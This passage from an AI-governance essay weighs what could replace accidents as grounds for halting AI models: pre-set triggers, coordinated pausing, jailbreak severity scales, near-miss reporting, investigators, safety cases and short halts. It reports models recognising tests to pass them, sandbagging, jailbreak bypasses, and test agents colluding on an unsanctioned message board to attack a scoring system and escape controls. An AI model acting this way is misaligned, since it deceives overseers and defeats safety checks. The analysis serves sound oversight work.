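Different tests can also miss the same dangerous models, because a model that recognises one test and behaves safely during it may well recognise the next. If only 50% of dangerous models failed the first test, instead of the original 90%, a model that passed it would have a 2.8% chance of being dangerous, up from 0.6%.

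Nobody knows how accurately evaluations identify dangerous models, partly because there are so few models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Researchers can build substitutes, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They had a team look for hidden abilities in five specially trained models. The team judged only one correctly, and two after it got deeper access, but five models are too few to give a detection rate.

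An accident, like a failed evaluation, is evidence that a model is dangerous, but its error rates are different. Suppose 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, while a safe one has a 0.1% chance. After a year, about 20 dangerous models and two safe ones will have caused an accident, so a model that has caused one has about a 91% chance of being dangerous. The other 80 dangerous models will have had no accident, so a clean year lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 4%. An accident is better grounds for a halt than one failed test, but passing a good test is much better grounds for leaving a model on the market than a clean record is.

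The right decision also depends on how much could be lost. The smallest loss that would justify a halt is the cost of the halt divided by the chance of danger. The table shows this loss for a halt that costs $1 billion.

| Evidence about the model | Chance that it is dangerous | Smallest loss that justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|
| An accident in the past year | 91% | $1.1 billion |
| Two independent tests flag it | 81% | $1.2 billion |
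| One test flags it | 32% | $3.1 billion |
| None | 5% | $20 billion |
| A year without an accident | 4% | $25 billion |
| One test clears it | 0.6% | $172 billion |

On these numbers, two independent failed tests are almost as good a reason for a halt as an accident. One failed test is enough if the possible loss is $10 billion, but not if it is $2 billion. If the possible loss is $100 billion, even an untested model should stay off the market until it passes a test, which is roughly the reasoning behind licensing. The cost of the halt matters just as much. Stopping a model for the few days that a second test takes costs far less than stopping it indefinitely, so a single bad result may justify a short halt when it could not justify a long one.

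### Victims, attention and near misses

Calculations like this rarely persuade the public. An accident has victims with names and families, and officials and voters learn of it at the same time. A failed test has no victims, and officials and voters do not learn of it together. People may even take it as good news because nothing bad happened.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and clearly above the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier course than people who did not. They felt safer, though they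 had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

The way someone describes a near miss can reverse its effect on the precautions people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later tested scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in storm season and drilling for oil in deep water. Their *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) reports that people took fewer precautions when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

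Both descriptions fit almost any red-team finding. A company can say the system worked because its testers found a jailbreak before any criminal did, while a critic can say the model would have helped the first criminal to think of the same trick. The facts are the same, but the company usually gets to describe them first. These experiments were about storms and spacecraft rather than AI, and choosing a course in an imaginary scenario differs from deciding whether to support a halt. Still, they suggest that officials should not expect a test result alone to alarm people, even when it should.

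Elections give officials another reason to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The study used real votes rather than an experiment, so it can't exclude every other explanation, but its findings fit what officials seem to believe about their own incentives.

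Halting an AI model is probably even harder to justify as prevention than building flood defences, because it takes a product away from people who were using it. Flood defences give a town a visible structure and construction jobs.

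## What could take an accident's place

No single measure makes a failed evaluation as persuasive as a crash. But a crash has several effects, and governments and companies have already tried other ways to produce most of them, some in AI and some in aviation and nuclear power.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Officials have to make a decision after a crash, but after a bad test result they can ask for another test, accept a measure short of a halt or wait for a repair, as regulators did with Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX. A trigger fixed in advance makes a halt harder to avoid, because the people who write it do not yet know which product it will stop or what the halt will cost.

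AI companies began writing such triggers into their safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical abilities, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations.

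This trigger slowed the release of OpenAI's Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown even though OpenAI had not established that the model had Critical abilities. Similar doubt about the nozzles at Davis-Besse had not been enough for the NRC to order a shutdown. But the trigger bound only OpenAI, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework within two weeks. No outsider could have stopped OpenAI from weakening the trigger, though nothing suggests that it meant to.

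### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops alone may simply lose ground to its rivals. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a trigger that would stop all the leading developers together. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
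3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, a contract between developers with penalties for breaking it, a single auditor that tests all the developers' models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor was the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

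An agreement between competitors to stop selling their products closely resembles a cartel. European and American antitrust law both forbid agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Developers could reduce the legal risk by making separate promises without discussing them, or by having the auditor pass on the news instead of talking to each other. Some might also abuse the scheme. A company that had fallen behind could welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a leader could trigger one to hold back its rivals.

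Auditors also have to check that the model on sale is the one they tested. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined in 2023 was not the version OpenAI released. An auditor could compare the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or a cloud provider could check a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if the weights change. But developers keep updating models after release, so a match on launch day is weak evidence that the model on sale a few months later is still the one auditors tested.

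A pause across several countries would be much harder to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the tools it would need. Governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but there were no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or of software that reliably monitors what chips are used for.

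The proposal also doesn't say how dangerous a capability must be to justify a halt, or how similar two models must be for one's failure to justify halting the other. Companies would argue about both.

### What became of the promises to pause

Developers have not adopted the scheme, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment by a single company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.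 Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" that the company replaced with more flexible responses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise. A trigger can only partly take an accident's place if the company that wrote it can cancel it when it becomes burdensome.

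Even before Anthropic changed its policy, other companies had promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy at the time scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 54%.

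SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the promises in its published framework. This gives the promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, and $1 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

OpenAI has since moved closer to coordinated pausing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post that calls for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and for developers to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. The post does not define the thresholds or explain how to pass them. The 2023 scheme has the same gaps, and only a government could make all developers fill them in the same way.

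### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anyone can see that a crash with 189 deaths is worse than a burst tyre. A jailbreak offers no such measure, and in June 2026 the government and Anthropic could agree that a bypass existed but not on whether it mattered. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
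- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In July Anthropic published a fuller draft that adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak cannot be fixed quickly or reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

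Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point also stands for a multiple, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities, much like multiplying a probability by a loss. That is sensible for ordinary crime, but it can give a minor trick that everyone knows the same total as a devastating one that only a few people know. The power to raise a level is therefore essential for irreversible harms.

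The draft's examples show a different difficulty. In them, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021 this would have been a serious jailbreak, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. The scale is therefore based on the view that only added risk matters. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass revealed nothing that weaker models could not find, so it would presumably have been CJS-0, the lowest level, although it led to two models being taken off the market. Officials who thought the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos would have scored it much higher. A common scale would have shown exactly where Anthropic and these officials disagreed, but they would still have needed a test to settle the disagreement.

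*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a rival scale. The scale also measures how dangerous the unlocked content is and how widely the technique has spread, but it adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single question or through a long task the model carries out by itself. The proposal's main advantage is that the government would run a permanent process around the scale. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and base the response on the results. That would be much fairer than letting a developer rate jailbreaks of its own models.

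Since 1990, nuclear power has had an international severity scale that runs from 0 to 7. It helps people compare accidents, but the first rating can be badly wrong. Japan initially rated the Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month. An agency regulating AI would need a way to act before the final rating.

A scale also doesn't help with jailbreaks that nobody reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Anthropic set up a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing, but it doesn't pay them and covers only cybersecurity.

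### Reporting near misses

Where accidents are too rare to give even a rough frequency, regulators can count near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme to identify accident precursors. Its analysts take what went wrong at a plant and estimate the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. They count an event or defect as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. They estimated about 6 in 1,000 for the combined defects at Davis-Besse, so the agency could treat the case as one of the worst in its records although nothing had melted.

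Aviation relies more on people's willingness to report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. NASA receives the reports and removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days.

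The AI rules are much narrower, as a comparison of what counts as reportable makes clear.

| Scheme | What counts | A danger seen only in a test |
|---|---|---|
| NRC precursor programme | An event or defect that creates at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage | Counts if the test reveals a real defect in a plant |
| Aviation's confidential reports | Almost anything that a pilot, controller or mechanic considers unsafe | Can be reported |
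| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls | Deception does not count in a test designed to elicit it |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Does not count unless harm follows |

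Neither the California nor the EU definition would have covered Amazon's bypass, because it harmed nobody and no model deceived its developer. SB 53 might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face either. Nobody was hurt, so California would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for tests might not have applied, because the break-in began in a test of hacking rather than deception, but a company's lawyers would still have had many grounds to argue that the law didn't cover it.

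Reporting deadlines are short once an incident qualifies. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Chinese guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but are aimed at AI services rather than research.

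Regulators get some test results in other ways. Under SB 53, developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies that follow the EU code send evaluation results to the AI Office. But a company's periodic summary is a poor substitute for a prompt report of a single alarming event.

Excluding some tests makes sense because red-teamers routinely make models misbehave, and the results would overwhelm a regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers a better solution, though for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause. Urgent warnings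 could use a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, that channel cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

Even good reports may not show how often failures occur. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it ran. Eighty failures would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 runs, but 0.001% in 8 million. The figure now appears in the state's complaint against OpenAI, which shows why companies may choose not to report failures. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a promise like the FAA's not to punish honest mistakes would probably encourage more reports.

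Somebody must also act on the reports, which the FAA failed to do with its records of near misses around Reagan National Airport.

### Investigators with the power to demand evidence

After an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, so the public does not have to rely on the manufacturer's explanation. The NTSB can enter the site, take charge of the wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to contribute their expertise but keeps their lawyers out of the investigation. People who sue over a crash cannot use the NTSB's final report as evidence, so witnesses have less reason to be guarded. The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations, normally within 90 days.

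The closest equivalent for the Hugging Face break-in was METR's brief independent investigation, published in August 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This finding was valuable because it pointed to a cause that a developer could try to correct. A company that concluded the agents were merely cheating might have hidden the answers better without addressing the motive.

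METR is a private organisation and cannot compel anyone to hand over logs or answer questions. It studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, whereas an air-accident board would also ask what managers knew beforehand. That question about OpenAI is part of California's suit, so a court may have to answer it years later. Companies also decide how freely outsiders can write about them. None of the 12 safety policies that Stelling and colleagues examined included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

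A law could give AI investigators most of the NTSB's powers without creating a licensing system, but it would also have to require companies to keep the evidence. Aircraft carry flight recorders, whereas an AI company may delete the logs of a test or never make them. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If every developer did this, investigators could reconstruct most incidents in far more detail than they can reconstruct a crash.

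An investigation still needs a starting point, and for the NTSB that is usually a crash that nobody disputes. AI investigators would need the power to open an inquiry into a serious test result, because if they had to wait for harm, they would never have examined Amazon's finding. They would also need to work fast, because an air-crash inquiry can take a year, and an AI company may replace a model twice in that time.

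### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case removes the need for a crash to prove that a hazard is real, because the developer must show that its product is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For AI, the argument is usually that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that it is unlikely to try.

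British law has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The regulator can refuse to accept a case without proving that the platform will explode, and an installation may not operate without an accepted case. Nuclear regulators acted similarly in 1979, 2013 and 2016, when they closed reactors whose proof of safety had failed.

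For AI, the idea has moved quickly from research papers to company policy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

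The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found it full of errors and concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily produce a similarly flawed safety case. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

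Unlike aircraft, AI models may produce much of the evidence about their own safety if they do much of a company's research. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model that is good at deception could manipulate that evidence. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test also undermines the argument for its safety, even if no one intended it.

A good safety case would therefore name in advance the findings that would invalidate it. If a company claimed that its safeguards stopped all serious help with cyberattacks, it could specify how severe a jailbreak would have to be to disprove that claim. A jailbreak that severe could then justify a halt without an argument about the chance of catastrophe, while minor bypasses like those Anthropic predicted at Fable's launch would not invalidate the whole case. A severity scale would be most useful for setting this threshold.

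### Halts that end soon

The remaining approach is to accept weaker proof and limit the damage from a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a model off the market costs $10 million a day and that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm over a year. A year-long halt would cost $3.65 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 36.5%. In the earlier example, the chance after one failed test was 32%, not quite enough to justify the halt.

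A ten-day halt costs only $100 million, but it also prevents less harm. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, ten days account for about $274 million of it, and the threshold is still 36.5%. So a shorter halt does not automatically need less proof. It does if the danger is greatest at the beginning, for example because a jailbreak has just become public and attackers are hurrying to use it before the company repairs it. If a fifth of the year's harm would come in those ten days, the halt would prevent $2 billion of harm and be worthwhile at a chance of only

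$100 million / $2 billion = 5%

An attacker can wait out a ten-day halt, so the company must use the time to repair the model, or investigators must use it to find out whether the danger is real. If the model passes a second test, the mistaken halt will have cost $100 million instead of billions.

OpenAI now has a very short version of this internally. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an unexplained alarm is enough to stop the work. Such a strict rule is practical because pausing one training job for a few hours causes little disruption, whereas nobody would take a product with hundreds of millions of users offline on the same evidence.

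A halt can be narrow as well as short. CNAS lists steps a government could take before cutting off public access, including fixing the particular jailbreak, strengthening safeguards generally and restricting access to verified users. In June, Anthropic could probably have sent every request about computer security to an older model while investigators examined Amazon's finding. Security professionals would have lost a useful tool, but most customers would not have noticed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly gave priority to safety research when it moved paused work into more secure environments.

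Short halts fail if officials can renew them indefinitely. An official who wanted to punish a company could issue one ten-day order after another, and the company would never know when it could sell its product. In American courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, and a judge can normally extend it only once, for good cause. A halt on an AI model could likewise lapse unless officials persuaded a judge with new evidence to extend it.

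Time limits on a halt order can also fail by expiring before anyone has finished the tests, which would give a company a reason to cooperate slowly. The order should therefore state what the company must do to restart, and the time limit should be paused while the company withholds the model or its logs. In June, Anthropic had no published condition to meet and no date on which the order would end.

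### Which measures to combine

| Substitute | Which job of an accident it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers fixed in advance | Forces a decision | Companies can rewrite their own |
| Severity scale | Shows how serious the event is | People can dispute the scores |
| Near-miss reports | Gives a rough frequency | AI rules leave out most test results |
| Independent investigation | Finds the cause | AI investigators need the company's consent |
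| Safety cases | Removes the need to prove the danger | The developer chooses the evidence |
| Short halts | Reduces the proof needed | Officials can renew them, or they can end too soon |

Safety cases, independent investigators and short halts make the strongest combination. The developer would state what it claims about its model and which findings would disprove the claim. Such a finding would trigger a brief halt while investigators with legal access checked it. Together, these measures would cover the proof, the cause and the decision, and each would make up for a weakness in another. For example, investigators can catch a developer that presents evidence selectively, and a fixed trigger gives officials less room to pick on a company they dislike.

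Near-miss reports would take longer to help, because estimating a frequency from them requires years of records. Collecting them takes few resources, though, so there is little reason to delay starting. A severity scale would be useful mainly for defining the triggers.

This combination would have suited the June dispute well. Investigators could have run the missing test of Amazon's technique on harder software flaws, and might have settled within days whether the order was justified. The combination would have been too slow for the Hugging Face break-in, unless OpenAI had been required to report the earlier escapes that California alleges.

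None of these measures attracts public attention the way an accident does. Alaga and Schuett hoped that each pause would serve as a warning shot and make stricter rules easier to pass. They also worried that repeated alarms without a disaster would make people stop listening. Astra is a discouraging example, since OpenAI's announcement and partial pause led to no new law.

An agency that already had these powers could often manage without public attention, as the NRC did when it closed five reactors in 1979. But Congress would first have to grant the powers, and public attention is hardest to replace at that stage. The features that make the substitutes work may even reduce that attention. Companies report more candidly if their reports are confidential, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. A narrow halt that most customers never notice is easier to order,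 but it gives voters little reason to ask what went wrong.
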